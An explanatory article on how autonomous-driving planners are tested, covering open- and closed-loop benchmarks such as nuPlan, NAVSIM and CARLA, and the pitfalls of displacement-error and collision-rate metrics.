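# Measuring the safety of autonomous-driving planners: collision rate, minimum distance and closed-loop scores

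## What a driving planner produces and how it is tested

A driving planner is the software in an automated vehicle that outputs the path and speed the vehicle should follow over the next few seconds. It sits between perception, which locates the road and other road users, and control, which works the steering, throttle and brakes. Researchers compare planners on benchmarks, each of which has a fixed set of driving scenes, a procedure for running a planner through them, and a formula that turns the outcome into a score. When a paper reports that one planner is safer than another, it usually means that the first scored better on a benchmark. How well that score measures safety depends on what the procedure does with the planner's output.

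### Inputs and outputs

The vehicle a planner controls is called the ego vehicle. Benchmarks differ in the information they give the planner about this vehicle and its surroundings. The company Motional built the nuPlan benchmark from 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. According to *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, by Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, a planner in nuPlan receives a goal position, the stretches of road that lead there and the last two seconds of observations. The observations are boxes with a position, heading and speed rather than camera images, because labelling software has already processed the sensor recordings. A detailed map supplies lanes and crosswalks. A planner tested on nuPlan therefore faces few perception errors.

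End-to-end planners start from raw sensor data instead. In the NAVSIM benchmark, they receive images from eight cameras, laser range measurements (LiDAR), the ego vehicle's speed and acceleration, and a command to go left, straight or right. The driving simulator CARLA offers similar sensors and describes the route as a series of points. Consecutive points can be hundreds of metres apart, according to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*.

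A planner usually outputs a trajectory, which is a list of timed poses, each with two coordinates and a heading. Planners tested on the nuScenes dataset commonly look three seconds ahead, those on NAVSIM four and those on nuPlan eight. At two poses per second, an eight-second trajectory has sixteen poses. Some planners output steering and throttle commands directly, but Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, find that trajectories have become the dominant format. Engineers can check a trajectory against road edges, other vehicles and comfort limits before the vehicle follows it. The effect of a steering command depends on the vehicle's state.

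### From a trajectory to motion

nuPlan, presented in *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024), does not require a planner's trajectory to be physically feasible. A planner may list a pose three metres to the left of the ego vehicle a tenth of a second from now. To keep such jumps out of the simulation, nuPlan uses a controller and a vehicle model to convert the requested trajectory into the vehicle's motion, a step called tracking.

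The controller is a linear quadratic regulator (LQR). It compares the ego vehicle's state with the state that the trajectory calls for, and computes the steering and acceleration that minimise

cost = Σ (eᵀQe + uᵀRu)

over the coming time steps. Here e holds the tracking errors in position, heading and speed, u holds the control inputs, and Q and R are weights. A large Q produces tight tracking with abrupt inputs. A large R produces gentle inputs and a vehicle that strays further from its plan.

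The inputs then go to a kinematic bicycle model, which merges each pair of wheels into one and ignores tyre slip. With position (x, y), heading θ, speed v, distance between the axles L, steering angle δ, acceleration a and time step Δt, the update is:

```
x ← x + v · cos θ · Δt
y ← y + v · sin θ · Δt
θ ← θ + (v / L) · tan δ · Δt
v ← v + a · Δt
```

A vehicle travelling at 8 m/s, with axles 3 m apart and the front wheel steered at 5 degrees, moves 0.8 m and turns 1.3 degrees in a 0.1-second step. The model moves the vehicle only along its heading, so the sideways jump cannot happen.

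The controller can also hide what a planner does. Bench2Drive, a benchmark that runs in CARLA, uses a simpler controller. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that this controller discards the planner's steering and aims at the next route point whenever that calls for a smaller angle or the tracking error is large. In some scenarios this happened in more than half of all frames. When they disabled the substitution and reran two widely cited end-to-end planners on ten routes, UniAD's Driving Score, CARLA's main score out of 100, fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's went from 52.37 to 52.49. The sample is small, but a 34-point drop for UniAD and none for VAD suggests that much of UniAD's original score came from the controller's steering.

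### Rules, imitation and reinforcement

A rule-based planner follows hand-written logic. The simplest one in nuPlan keeps to the centre of the lane and sets its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that computes acceleration from the ego vehicle's speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the closing speed. PDM-Closed, a stronger planner by Dauner and colleagues, combines three sideways offsets with five target speeds to make fifteen candidates, simulates four seconds of driving for each and outputs the one with the best score.

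A planner trained by imitation is a neural network that learns to reproduce the trajectories of human drivers or an expert program. Its known weakness is that small errors lead the vehicle into situations missing from the training data, where the errors grow.

Reinforcement learning trains a planner by trial and error, usually in simulation, using a numerical reward for good driving. *PerlAD* (2026), for example, trains a planner without rendering camera images and uses a learned model to predict how other road users respond to the ego vehicle's plan. Reward designers and evaluators share the difficulty of expressing good driving as a number.

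### One street scene under different tests

In this example, the ego vehicle travels at 8 m/s (29 km/h) on a street with one lane each way. A parked van blocks its lane from 30 to 36 m ahead, and a car approaches in the other lane at 10 m/s from 96 m away. The human driver who recorded the scene braked evenly, stopped after 22 m, let the car go by and pulled out after about eight seconds. The planner under test instead outputs a plan to hold 8 m/s and steer round the van at once. This plan puts the ego vehicle in the oncoming lane from 24 to 44 m along the road, between 3.0 and 5.5 seconds.

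In open-loop evaluation, the evaluator scores this plan but nobody carries it out. The ego vehicle repeats the human driver's motion and stops behind the van whatever the planner outputs. After three seconds, the planned position is about 6.5 m beyond the logged one, and that distance counts as error. The evaluator can also check whether the plan would hit the recorded car, but a three-second plan ends before the two vehicles meet. At the next planning step, the planner receives observations from where the human driver was, so its own mistakes never accumulate. As Guan and colleagues put it, the test covers situations that the expert's driving produced but not those that the planner's own driving would produce.

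In closed-loop evaluation, the simulator moves the ego vehicle to follow the plan, then calls the planner again from the new state. In nuPlan's standard setting, it does this ten times a second. The ego vehicle now actually pulls out, and the result depends on the oncoming car.

With non-reactive traffic, the oncoming car replays its recorded motion. Nothing blocked its lane in the recording, so it continues at a steady 10 m/s. The two vehicles collide head-on after 5.3 seconds at the 43 m mark, about a metre before the ego vehicle would have been back in its lane.

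With reactive traffic, the simulator also controls the car, which brakes when the ego vehicle appears in front of it. If the car slows at 3 m/s² from the third second on, it has only reached the 50 m mark when the ego vehicle pulls in at 44 m, and the two do not collide.

Whether this planner crashes therefore depends on a simulator setting. Neither result is clearly right, since a real driver might have braked earlier, later or not at all. In nuPlan's reactive mode, only vehicles react, using the IDM formula. Pedestrians and cyclists always replay their recorded motion, because Karnchanachari and colleagues judged their behaviour too uncooperative to model. Open-loop evaluation has no reactive version, since the ego vehicle never departs from its recorded motion.

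The choice between open and closed loop also changes the results. In Karnchanachari and colleagues' baseline tests, an imitation planner called UrbanDriver scored 0.90 in open loop and the IDM planner scored 0.30. In closed loop with non-reactive traffic, UrbanDriver scored 0.68 and IDM scored 0.73. The order of the planners reversed, although scores from the two modes are not directly comparable because they use different formulas.

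*NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) lies between the two. It calls the planner once, holds its four-second trajectory fixed and tracks it with an LQR and a bicycle model while the other road users replay their recorded motion. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes this as open-loop evaluation with simulation-based metrics, which seems fair, because the planner never replans from the situation its first decision creates. In the van scene, the test stops 1.3 seconds before the crash, with the ego vehicle beside the van and the oncoming car still 24 m away, so a check for collisions alone finds nothing wrong.

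*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten et al., 2025), the basis of NAVSIM v2, makes testing partly closed-loop. Other vehicles now react, and a second four-second stage follows the first. The second stage uses camera views rendered in advance from a grid of positions around the point the human driver reached after four seconds. The planner must produce a new trajectory from each view, and the views nearest the end of its first plan count most. This gives some indication of how well the planner recovers from a bad start, without running a full simulation.

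### The main benchmarks

The benchmarks in the table below draw their scenes from different sources. According to *CLEAR* (2026), nuScenes began as a perception research dataset of 1,000 scenes from a car with six cameras. It has no official planning test, so papers such as *MomADv2* (2026) report displacement error (the distance from the logged human position) and collision rate. nuPlan is also made of recordings, and NAVSIM reuses a subset of them. Much nuPlan research relies on Val14, a selection of 1,118 scenarios that *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) criticises for covering mostly basic driving.

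CARLA renders its towns and traffic with computer graphics, which allows a full closed loop with camera images, but the scenery differs from real streets. CARLA also allows much longer tests. The official validation routes average 12.4 km, according to *PlanT 2.0* (2025). *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) divides the task into 220 short routes, each with one difficult situation.

| Benchmark | Scenes | Length of a test | Who reacts to whom | Main score |
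|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Recorded | Usually a 3 s plan, from scenes of about 20 s | Nobody; the ego vehicle follows the log | Displacement error and collision rate |
| nuPlan, closed loop | Recorded, without camera images | 15 s | The planner responds to traffic; other vehicles replay the log or react by IDM | Closed-loop score (CLS) |
| NAVSIM v1 | Recorded | One 4 s plan | Nobody, once the plan is fixed | Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS) |
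| NAVSIM v2 | Recorded, plus views rendered in advance | Two stages of 4 s | Other vehicles react by IDM; the planner gets a second start | Extended PDMS (EPDMS) |
| CARLA Leaderboard | Synthetic | Routes of several kilometres | The planner and the traffic react to each other | Driving Score |
| Bench2Drive | Synthetic (CARLA) | Routes of about 150 m | The planner and the traffic react to each other | Driving Score and success rate |

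The success rate in the last row counts a route as a success only if its Driving Score is a perfect 100, as *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) explains.

Newer simulators such as HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey try to combine real scenery with a closed loop. They rebuild recorded streets as three-dimensional models and render new camera views wherever the ego vehicle goes. The planner in *Lao Siji* (2026) was developed for a driving challenge that NVIDIA ran on AlpaSim in 2026. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues point out that HUGSIM still scores the trajectory the planner predicted rather than the path the vehicle drove.

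### What the evaluator cannot observe

Evaluators want to know how often a planner would hurt someone on real roads. No test in the table can observe this, because serious crashes are rare, the scenes are a small sample of traffic, and the other road users are recorded or simulated with formulas. Evaluators therefore use indirect measures of safety, each based on an assumption. They use displacement error on the assumption that a planner that drives much like a careful human is probably careful too. For collision rate, they assume that collisions in the test scenes predict collisions on the road, and for minimum distance and time to collision, that near misses are a sign of future crashes.

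Any proxy measure can fail to reflect what it represents, most simply when the vehicle stops. A vehicle that never moves rarely hits anything, and under nuPlan's rules the ego vehicle is not at fault if another road user hits it while it is stationary. Karnchanachari and colleagues say that their metrics reward conservative driving, so a planner that avoids collisions and stays on the road may outscore one meant to drive like a person.

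Benchmark designers respond by scoring progress alongside safety. nuPlan, for instance, gives zero to a planner that covers less than 20% of the distance the human driver covered. This rule penalizes a vehicle that never sets off, but in the van scene a planner can satisfy it without passing the van. Suppose the human drives 22 m to the van, pulls out at eight seconds and averages 6 m/s until the test ends at fifteen seconds, covering 64 m in all. A planner that drives up to the van and stays there has covered 34% of that distance, so it avoids both a collision and the zero score.

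## Measuring distance from the human driver's path

The simplest open-loop measures compare a plan with the logged human trajectory, which is the path and timing that a human driver followed in the recorded scene. They require no simulator and no labels for other road users. A planner scores well if it puts the ego vehicle where the human driver had it at the same moment.

### Displacement, heading and misses

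Suppose a plan has K poses. At pose k, the planner puts the vehicle at (x̂ₖ, ŷₖ) with heading θ̂ₖ, while the human driver was at (xₖ, yₖ) with heading θₖ. The displacement error eₖ is the straight-line distance between the two positions. Papers usually label this error "L2".

```
eₖ  = √((x̂ₖ − xₖ)² + (ŷₖ − yₖ)²)
ADE = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_K) / K
FDE = e_K
AHE = (|θ̂₁ − θ₁| + … + |θ̂_K − θ_K|) / K
FHE = |θ̂_K − θ_K|
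```

Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the planned and human-driven positions over the whole plan, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the plan's last pose. Average and final heading error (AHE and FHE) are the equivalent measures for direction. Displacement error depends on timing as well as the shape of the path. A plan that follows the human's path exactly, but at 9 m/s instead of 8 m/s, is 3 m off after three seconds.

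A mean error can hide an occasional plan that is far off. If 99 plans are 0.5 m off and one is 50 m off, the mean error is about 1 m, about the same as if every plan were 1 m off. Evaluators therefore also report a miss rate, the share of plans whose largest error exceeds a threshold. Thresholds vary. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), which tests language-model planners on nuPlan scenes, uses thresholds of 2.0 m over one second, 3.2 m over two and 6.0 m over three.

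### nuPlan's open-loop score

nuPlan combines all five measures into one number between 0 and 1. The evaluator reduces both trajectories to one pose per second and compares them over three, five and eight seconds. Dauner and colleagues give the formula that turns each error w into a sub-score:

```
s(w) = max(0, 1 − w / w_max)
```

The bound w_max is 8 m for the two displacement errors and 0.8 radians (46 degrees) for the two heading errors. The score for a scenario is then

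```
score = M × (s_ADE + s_FDE + 2·s_AHE + 2·s_FHE) / 6
```

M is a gate, a sub-score that multiplies the total. A plan is a miss if it is more than 6 m from the human driver's path at three seconds, 8 m at five or 16 m at eight. If more than 30% of the plans in a scenario are misses, M is 0, which makes the total score 0. Otherwise M is 1.

For example, a planner with an ADE of 2 m, an FDE of 4 m, an AHE of 0.04 radians and an FHE of 0.08 radians gets sub-scores of 0.75, 0.50, 0.95 and 0.90, and an overall score of 0.825.

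Heading carries two thirds of the weight, and on a straight road almost any plan gets the heading right. A plan that is 5 m ahead of the human driver after three seconds, 7 m after five and 15 m (about three car lengths) after eight does not count as a miss, so with a perfect heading it still scores at least 0.67. The formula also does not include other road users. Karnchanachari and colleagues say their open-loop metrics measure only closeness to the human trajectory, so a plan that runs into a pedestrian loses points only for being in a different place from the human driver.

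### Two conventions on nuScenes

Papers that use nuScenes usually compare the planner's position with the human driver's every half second for three seconds. They report an error for one, two and three seconds, and give the mean of those three figures as the main result. However, some papers compute the three figures one way and some another.

The code released with UniAD takes the error at the horizon itself, so its two-second figure is the error at exactly two seconds. The code for VAD and for ST-P3, an older end-to-end planner, averages every error up to the horizon, so its two-second figure is the mean of the errors at 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. For a plan with errors of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.1 m at successive half-second steps, the results are:

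| Convention | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error at the horizon (UniAD) | 0.30 m | 1.00 m | 2.10 m | 1.13 m |
| Error averaged up to the horizon (ST-P3, VAD) | 0.20 m | 0.50 m | 0.93 m | 0.54 m |

The averaged convention more than halves the headline figure and gives more weight to early errors. Because these errors enter all three figures being averaged, the first second of the plan makes up 61% of the headline figure's weighting and the last second only 11%. Plans tend to go wrong late, so this convention gives the least weight to the part of the plan where a collision is most likely to appear.

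Several planners have been evaluated with both codebases. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) explains how the codebases differ and is the source of the figures below for UniAD and VAD-Base. The lattice planner comes from Look (2026), *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*. It is a hand-written method that samples smooth curves and picks the one that scores best. LOWP is the learned planner from *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* (2026).

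| Planner | Error at the horizon | Error averaged up to the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 1.03 m | 0.69 m |
| VAD-Base | 1.22 m | 0.72 m |
| Lattice planner | 0.74 m | 0.43 m |
| LOWP | 0.58 m | 0.30 m |

UniAD has a smaller error than VAD-Base in both columns. However, a reader who compares VAD-Base's 0.72 m from one column with UniAD's 1.03 m from the other will wrongly conclude that VAD-Base's error is 30% smaller. This mistake is easy to make because both numbers appear in the literature as "average L2 on nuScenes".

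### Small errors that crash and large errors that are safe

Displacement error measures how far a plan is from the human driver's path but not in which direction. Suppose the driver passes a parked car with 0.5 m to spare. A plan that runs 0.6 m closer to the car throughout would scrape it, while one that runs 0.6 m further out would leave more room. Both plans have an error of 0.6 m under either convention, which is a respectable result on nuScenes.

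The measure also counts any departure from one human's choice as error, even when the alternative is just as good. If a box lies in the middle of a wide lane and the human passes 1.5 m to the left of it, a plan that passes 1.5 m to the right is 3 m off at that point. A plan that drives straight over the box is only 1.5 m off, so it has a smaller error than the plan that avoids the box. Similarly, a network trained to minimise distance from the paths of many drivers, some passing left and some right, can learn to steer between them.

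A safe plan can also score badly because it waits longer than the human driver did. In the scene with the parked van, the human driver pulled out after about eight seconds. Suppose the driver accelerated at 2 m/s², and the planner, run at that moment, outputs a plan to wait three more seconds. The planned position is then 1 m behind the human's after one second, 4 m after two and 9 m after three. The headline error is 4.67 m by UniAD's convention and 2.10 m by VAD's, and nuPlan would count the plan as a miss. The plan is not dangerous, and it might be the better choice if another car were coming.

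nuPlan's designers knew of the problem early. When Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues (2021), in *nuPlan*, announced the benchmark, they called open-loop evaluation with L2-based metrics unsuitable for judging long-term planning fairly.

### Planners that see nothing

In 2023, two groups showed that a planner can get a low error on nuScenes with very little information about the road. These results still affect how researchers treat the measure.

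Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, built a planner called AD-MLP that uses no cameras, LiDAR or map. Its input is 21 numbers: position and heading at four past moments, current velocity and acceleration, and a command to go left, straight or right. A small network with two hidden layers turns these into six future poses. AD-MLP's average error was 0.29 m, against 0.37 m for a version of VAD that uses cameras and the vehicle's speed.

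Zhai and colleagues removed inputs from AD-MLP to find where its accuracy came from. With past positions alone, the error was 0.97 m. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49 m, adding velocity to 0.35 m and adding the command to 0.29 m. The command contains information about the path being predicted, because the usual procedure sets it to "left" or "right" when the recorded vehicle moves more than 2 m sideways in the next three seconds. The comparison table also lists UniAD at 1.03 m, but that is its error at the prediction horizon, while the other figures are averages. UniAD's comparable figure is 0.69 m, so AD-MLP still has the lower error, but by much less than the table suggests. Zhai and colleagues called AD-MLP an impractical toy that could not drive in the real world.

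Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, objected to AD-MLP's use of past positions as an input, because those positions came from a human driver and so reflect some of the driver's skill. Without them, the network's distance from the human driver's path was still only 0.35 m. Even for a rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed, the distance was only 0.83 m.

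They then tampered with the inputs of VAD, which had an error of 0.37 m to begin with:

| Change to VAD's input | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m |
| All camera images blank | 0.46 m |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m |
| Speed set to 100 m/s | 208 m |

With blank images, VAD detected no objects, yet its plans hardly changed. When its planning module did not receive the vehicle's speed, blanking the cameras raised the error from 1.25 to 4.33 m. The network can therefore use camera images, but it relies on them little when it receives the vehicle's speed. Li and colleagues attribute this to the data, since 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving, where continuing as before is usually right.

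Their own camera-based planner, BEV-Planner, learns only from recorded trajectories, without labels for objects or lanes. Its error was 0.55 m without the vehicle's speed and acceleration as inputs. Adding them reduced the error to 0.35 m, which was no better than the network that had no cameras.

Li and colleagues corrected the usual way of counting collisions and also added the curb collision rate, the share of plans in which the vehicle crosses a road boundary. This measure ranked planners differently from displacement error. The camera-less network had a smaller displacement error than a version of UniAD that receives the vehicle's speed (0.35 m against 0.46 m), but it crossed the boundary more often (2.93% of plans against 1.59%). When they trained BEV-Planner to recognise the road layout as well, its boundary crossings fell from 4.26% to 2.60% but its displacement error rose from 0.55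 to 0.96 m, so a developer who looked only at displacement error would have rejected the change.

As with collision rate, a vehicle can score well on the new measure by barely moving. When VAD received a false speed of zero, it planned to stay almost still, and its rate of boundary crossings halved to 1.23%.

Dauner and colleagues found something similar on nuPlan. Their planner PDM-Open beat every baseline they tested in open loop, although it receives only the ego vehicle's recent motion and the centre line of the lane for the next 120 m, and no information about other road users. The centre line matters on nuPlan because plans there last eight seconds, long enough for the road to bend.

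### Why researchers still report it

In 2026, papers on end-to-end planners still routinely report displacement error on nuScenes. *FactorDrive* (2026), *MomWorld* (2026) and *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) all report it beside NAVSIM scores. *CodeWAM* (2026) does too, but warns that it measures agreement with recorded motion, not the quality of closed-loop driving. In *PrismAD*, Ding, Lin and colleagues (2026) withhold the vehicle's speed from their planner, as Li and colleagues did. The better of their two versions has a displacement error of 0.55 m, matching BEV-Planner's 2023 result under the same restriction.

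Papers also continue to use both conventions. *FactorDrive* follows ST-P3, while *MomWorld* takes the error at the horizon. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) lists nuScenes errors from 0.22 to 0.65 m for recent planners that reason before they drive. It marks some results as following the ST-P3 convention and others as following UniAD's, but leaves many unmarked, so the order of the list means little. Some reported gains are also tiny. LOWP's error is 0.296 m, six millimetres lower than its predecessor's 0.302 m.

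There are decent reasons to keep the measure. An evaluator can compute it for any recorded drive in moments, without rendering images or modelling traffic, and the same plans always give the same number. It also uses real sensor data, so a simulator's graphics can't mislead the planner. Autoware Foundation's *displacement based metrics*, part of the documentation for an open-source driving system, defines these errors for that system's evaluator.

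The distance also reflects how well a network imitates the driver. If a change to the code doubles the error on the same scenes, the network has probably become worse at copying the driver, and the developer can see this within an hour. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* defends open-loop testing on these grounds and attributes the method's poor reputation to the mix of scenes. Of the 6,019 test samples in nuScenes, 5,309 have the command to go straight. In the others, errors are larger and differences between planners are clearer. UniAD's error, for example, is 0.98 m going straight, 1.27 m in right turns and 1.48 m in left turns.

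That defence holds for debugging. More turns in the test set would expose planners that only extrapolate their speed, but the plan that scrapes the parked car would still have the same error as the one that gives it room. Closed-loop results are another reason for caution. In Ding and colleagues' tables, the open-loop errors of the planners SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive differ by only 4 cm, but in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test made up of near-certain collisions, SparseDrive crashes in 93.9% of runs and DiffusionDrive in 51.9%.

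### Rating several trajectories instead of one

A newer approach measures distance from several trajectories that people have graded, instead of from a single human trajectory. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, introduced it with a dataset of 4,021 recorded 20-second segments, chosen for situations that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the grading works.

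Raters first find the moment when the vehicle has to make a decision. A prediction model proposes up to 64 trajectories from that moment, and software reduces them to a varied set, usually of fewer than twelve. The raters choose three, including at least one they consider appropriate, and grade each from 0 to 10. Each trajectory starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficient driving. Raters can deduct more when several faults occur together.

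The rater feedback score then measures how close the planner comes to each graded trajectory, three and five seconds ahead. Around each one lies a rectangle in which the planner receives the full grade. At three seconds it extends 4.0 m forwards and backwards and 1.0 m to either side, and at five seconds 7.2 m and 1.8 m. These limits apply at 11 m/s and above. They shrink in proportion as the initial speed falls, down to half size below 1.4 m/s. Outside the rectangle, the grade decays:

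```
score = grade × 0.1^(r − 1),   r = max(Δ_long / τ_long, Δ_lat / τ_lat)
```

Δ is the distance from the graded trajectory, lengthways or sideways, and τ is the limit in that direction. The evaluator takes the best result among the three trajectories at each of the two times, averages the two results, and raises the average to 4 if it is lower. For example, a plan at 11 m/s that is 1.5 m to the side of a trajectory graded 10 at three seconds scores 10 × 0.1^0.5 = 3.2 for that time. If it is back inside the rectangle at five seconds, it scores 10 for that time and 6.6 overall.

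This solves the problem of the driver who waits longer behind the van, as long as the raters graded such a trajectory. If they took one point off for inefficiency, the waiting plan scores 9, however far it is from the human's trajectory.

Xu and colleagues compared the rater feedback score with ADE on 19 entries to Waymo's public leaderboard and found that the two agree only roughly. WayNet's ADE of 2.8 m was among the best, but its rater feedback score was well below most of the others. HMVLM had a worse ADE than many entries, but its rater feedback score of 7.74 was near the top. The highest-rated planner they describe, Poutine, scored 7.99 after reinforcement learning with the rater feedback score as its reward. AutoVLA, which used ADE as the reward, scored 7.56. Xu and colleagues attribute most of that gap to the reward. However, the two planners also learned from different data, and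 training on the test measure would be expected to raise a planner's score.

To test the score itself, training data, cameras and repeated sampling were added in turn to one model, and its score rose from 7.14 to 7.39. This confirms that the score improves with changes that ought to help, but it is weaker evidence of the score's validity than a link to crashes would be.

Three graded trajectories also can't cover every path a planner might take. In one of the paper's examples, a planner drives fast between two graded options, staying in the lane and changing lanes, and gets the minimum score of 4 because nobody graded that path. A sensible fourth option would also get 4, and so would a plan that copies a trajectory graded 2. The rectangles also allow large deviations. At 8 m/s, the sideways limit after three seconds is 0.84 m, so the plan that scrapes a parked car by driving 0.6 m too close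 can still get full marks.

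## Counting collisions

Unlike displacement error, collision rate accounts for other road users. It measures how often the ego vehicle hits something. Checking for a collision is simple geometry, but evaluators differ in which contacts they count and what they divide by. These choices can double a planner's rate or reverse the ranking of two planners.

### From boxes to a count

The evaluator represents each road user as a rectangle seen from above. For an ego vehicle of length ℓ and width w, with its centre at (x, y) and heading θ, the four corners are

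```
(x, y) ± (ℓ/2)·(cos θ, sin θ) ± (w/2)·(−sin θ, cos θ)
```

The trajectory gives the ego vehicle's position and heading at each time step. In nuPlan, a planner's poses refer to the centre of the rear axle, so the centre of the vehicle's bounding box lies further forward. At each step, the evaluator compares this box with the box of every other road user. Two boxes are separate if a straight line parallel to a side of one of them fits between them. Otherwise they overlap, and the evaluator records a contact.

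A small change in heading can determine whether two cars' bounding boxes overlap. Two cars, each 5 m long and 2 m wide, stand side by side with their centres 2.3 m apart. The gap between them is 0.3 m when they are parallel, but if one turns by 10 degrees, its corners swing out by about 0.4 m and the boxes overlap.

A planner's collisions can also be missed if the checks are too far apart. At 15 m/s, a car moves 7.5 m in half a second, so checking its 5 m box every half second leaves 2.5 m of road unchecked between time steps, enough to miss a pedestrian. *nuReasoning* (2026), a benchmark for rare driving situations, avoids this by interpolating each five-second plan to a pose every 0.1 seconds.

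The evaluator decides which overlaps count as collisions. *nuReasoning* treats any overlap as a contact, but an early CARLA benchmark, described in *Driving Benchmark Performance Metrics*, counted a collision with a vehicle only if the impact exceeded a threshold. If a contact lasts for several time steps, nuPlan counts one collision and ignores that road user for the rest of the scenario. The collision check in *l5kit.evaluation.metrics module*, part of Woven Planet's driving toolkit, stops at the first collision it finds.

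If a run continues after a crash, the collision count also depends on what the planner does next. *PlanT 2.0* describes a planner in CARLA that often kept accelerating after a collision and hit more vehicles. Its training data contained only successful drives, so it had no examples of what to do after a crash. It could have lost fewer points by staying still until the simulator removed the other vehicles.

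### Choosing the denominator

Suppose two planners drive the same ten scenarios of 15 seconds each, with ten checks for collisions a second. Planner A covers 1,000 m in total. It hits one car in one scenario and two cyclists in another, and these contacts last 30 time steps altogether. Planner B drives slowly and covers 200 m in total. It hits one car and stays in contact with it for 60 time steps.

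| Measure | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Time steps with an overlap | 2% | 4% |
| Scenarios with a collision | 20% | 10% |
| Collisions per scenario | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Collisions per kilometre | 3 | 5 |

Planner B has a lower collision rate per scenario but a higher one per kilometre. The rate per time step mostly reflects how long the vehicles stay in contact, which has little to do with safety. In open-loop testing, the rate is usually the share of plans that contain a collision.

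A collision rate per scenario is easy to interpret when every planner faces the same situations, but it favours a planner that drives less. For example, *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) reports that adding its refinement method to VAD reduced collisions on 220 routes by 17%, from 117 to 97. Collisions per kilometre fell by 31%, from 8.19 to 5.62. These figures imply that the vehicle drove about 17.3 km with the refinement instead of 14.3 km, which gave it more opportunities to crash.

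The difference is much larger for planners that hardly move. In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained a planner of the same name by reinforcement learning in CARLA and compared it with eleven others. An episode ended when the vehicle hit something, got stuck, strayed from its lane or completed 3 km. TIRL-SAC, one of the eleven, was trained only with a penalty for collisions. It collided in 8.3% of training episodes, compared with 19.0% for DriveVLM-RL, but travelled an average of only 14 m per episode, compared with 1,347 m. Huang and colleagues report 130.8 collisions per kilometre for TIRL-SAC and 1.61 for DriveVLM-RL.

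These figures are not quite consistent. For TIRL-SAC, collisions in 8.3% of 14 m episodes would make about 5.9 per kilometre, and the same calculation gives 0.14 for DriveVLM-RL. The averages probably weight episodes differently. By either calculation, TIRL-SAC has a much higher collision rate per kilometre than DriveVLM-RL, despite its lower rate per episode.

### Counting errors on nuScenes

The usual open-loop collision rate on nuScenes had several faults, which Zhai and colleagues and Li and colleagues identified in 2023.

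The first was a coarse grid. The standard code drew other road users onto a map of 0.5 m cells and checked whether the ego vehicle touched an occupied cell. A cell can count as occupied even if an object only partly fills it, so a vehicle that passes close by can appear to hit the object. Zhai and colleagues ran the check on the human drivers' own paths, none of which involved a collision, and found false collisions in about 2% of validation samples. With 0.6 m cells, the figure rose to 3.0%. Published rates for planners were well below 1%. Those rates average over time steps, so the figures are not directly comparable, but false collisions were common enough to distort a comparison between planners.

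The code also kept the ego vehicle's box pointing in its initial direction throughout the plan. After a 30-degree turn, the front of a 5 m car is about 1.25 m to the side of the unturned box's front. The check can therefore miss a collision on the inside of the bend and report a false one on the outside.

Finally, the code averaged overlaps over time steps. Li and colleagues replaced this with a rule that counts a plan as a collision if it overlaps anything at any step:

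```
old:        CR(t) = (steps up to t with an overlap) / N,   N = t / 0.5 s
corrected:  CR(t) = 1 if any step up to t has an overlap, otherwise 0
```

Suppose a plan overlaps a crossing car at 2.5 seconds and is clear of it at three. The old rule gives the plan a three-second value of one sixth because it averages in the five sixths of the plan without a collision, while the corrected rule gives it a value of 1.

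Li and colleagues also estimated the vehicle's heading from successive positions and reduced the cells to 0.1 m. They then re-measured planners whose developers had released their trained networks. The published figures below come from Zhai and colleagues' comparison table. The headline figure is the mean of the rates at one, two and three seconds.

| Planner | Published headline | Corrected headline | Corrected rate at 3 s |
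|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.31% | 0.62% | 1.27% |
| VAD-Base, given the vehicle's speed | 0.14% | 0.33% | 0.67% |

Both headline rates roughly doubled. The new definition can only raise a rate, while the finer grid removes false alarms, so the increase is the net effect of several changes. UniAD's rate also rose partly because Li and colleagues switched off a final step in which UniAD adjusts its path to avoid other vehicles. With that step on, the rate was 0.51%.

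The corrected average collision rate still understates how often plans collide, because a plan that first hits something in its last second counts in only one of the three figures being averaged. 1.27% of UniAD's plans hit something within three seconds, which is twice the average rate.

Some sophisticated planners also look less impressive under the corrected figures. VAD had a collision rate of 1.09% when neither its perception stage nor its planning stage received the vehicle's speed, while a rule of continuing straight ahead at the current speed had a rate of 1.08%.

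No correction makes the recorded traffic react to the planner. When Li and colleagues gave VAD a false speed of zero, it planned to stay almost still, and its collision rate rose from 0.33% to 7.98%. This is probably because the recorded vehicles behind it kept moving through the space that the human driver had left. On nuScenes, every overlap counts against the planner, so standing still is a poor way to get a low collision rate.

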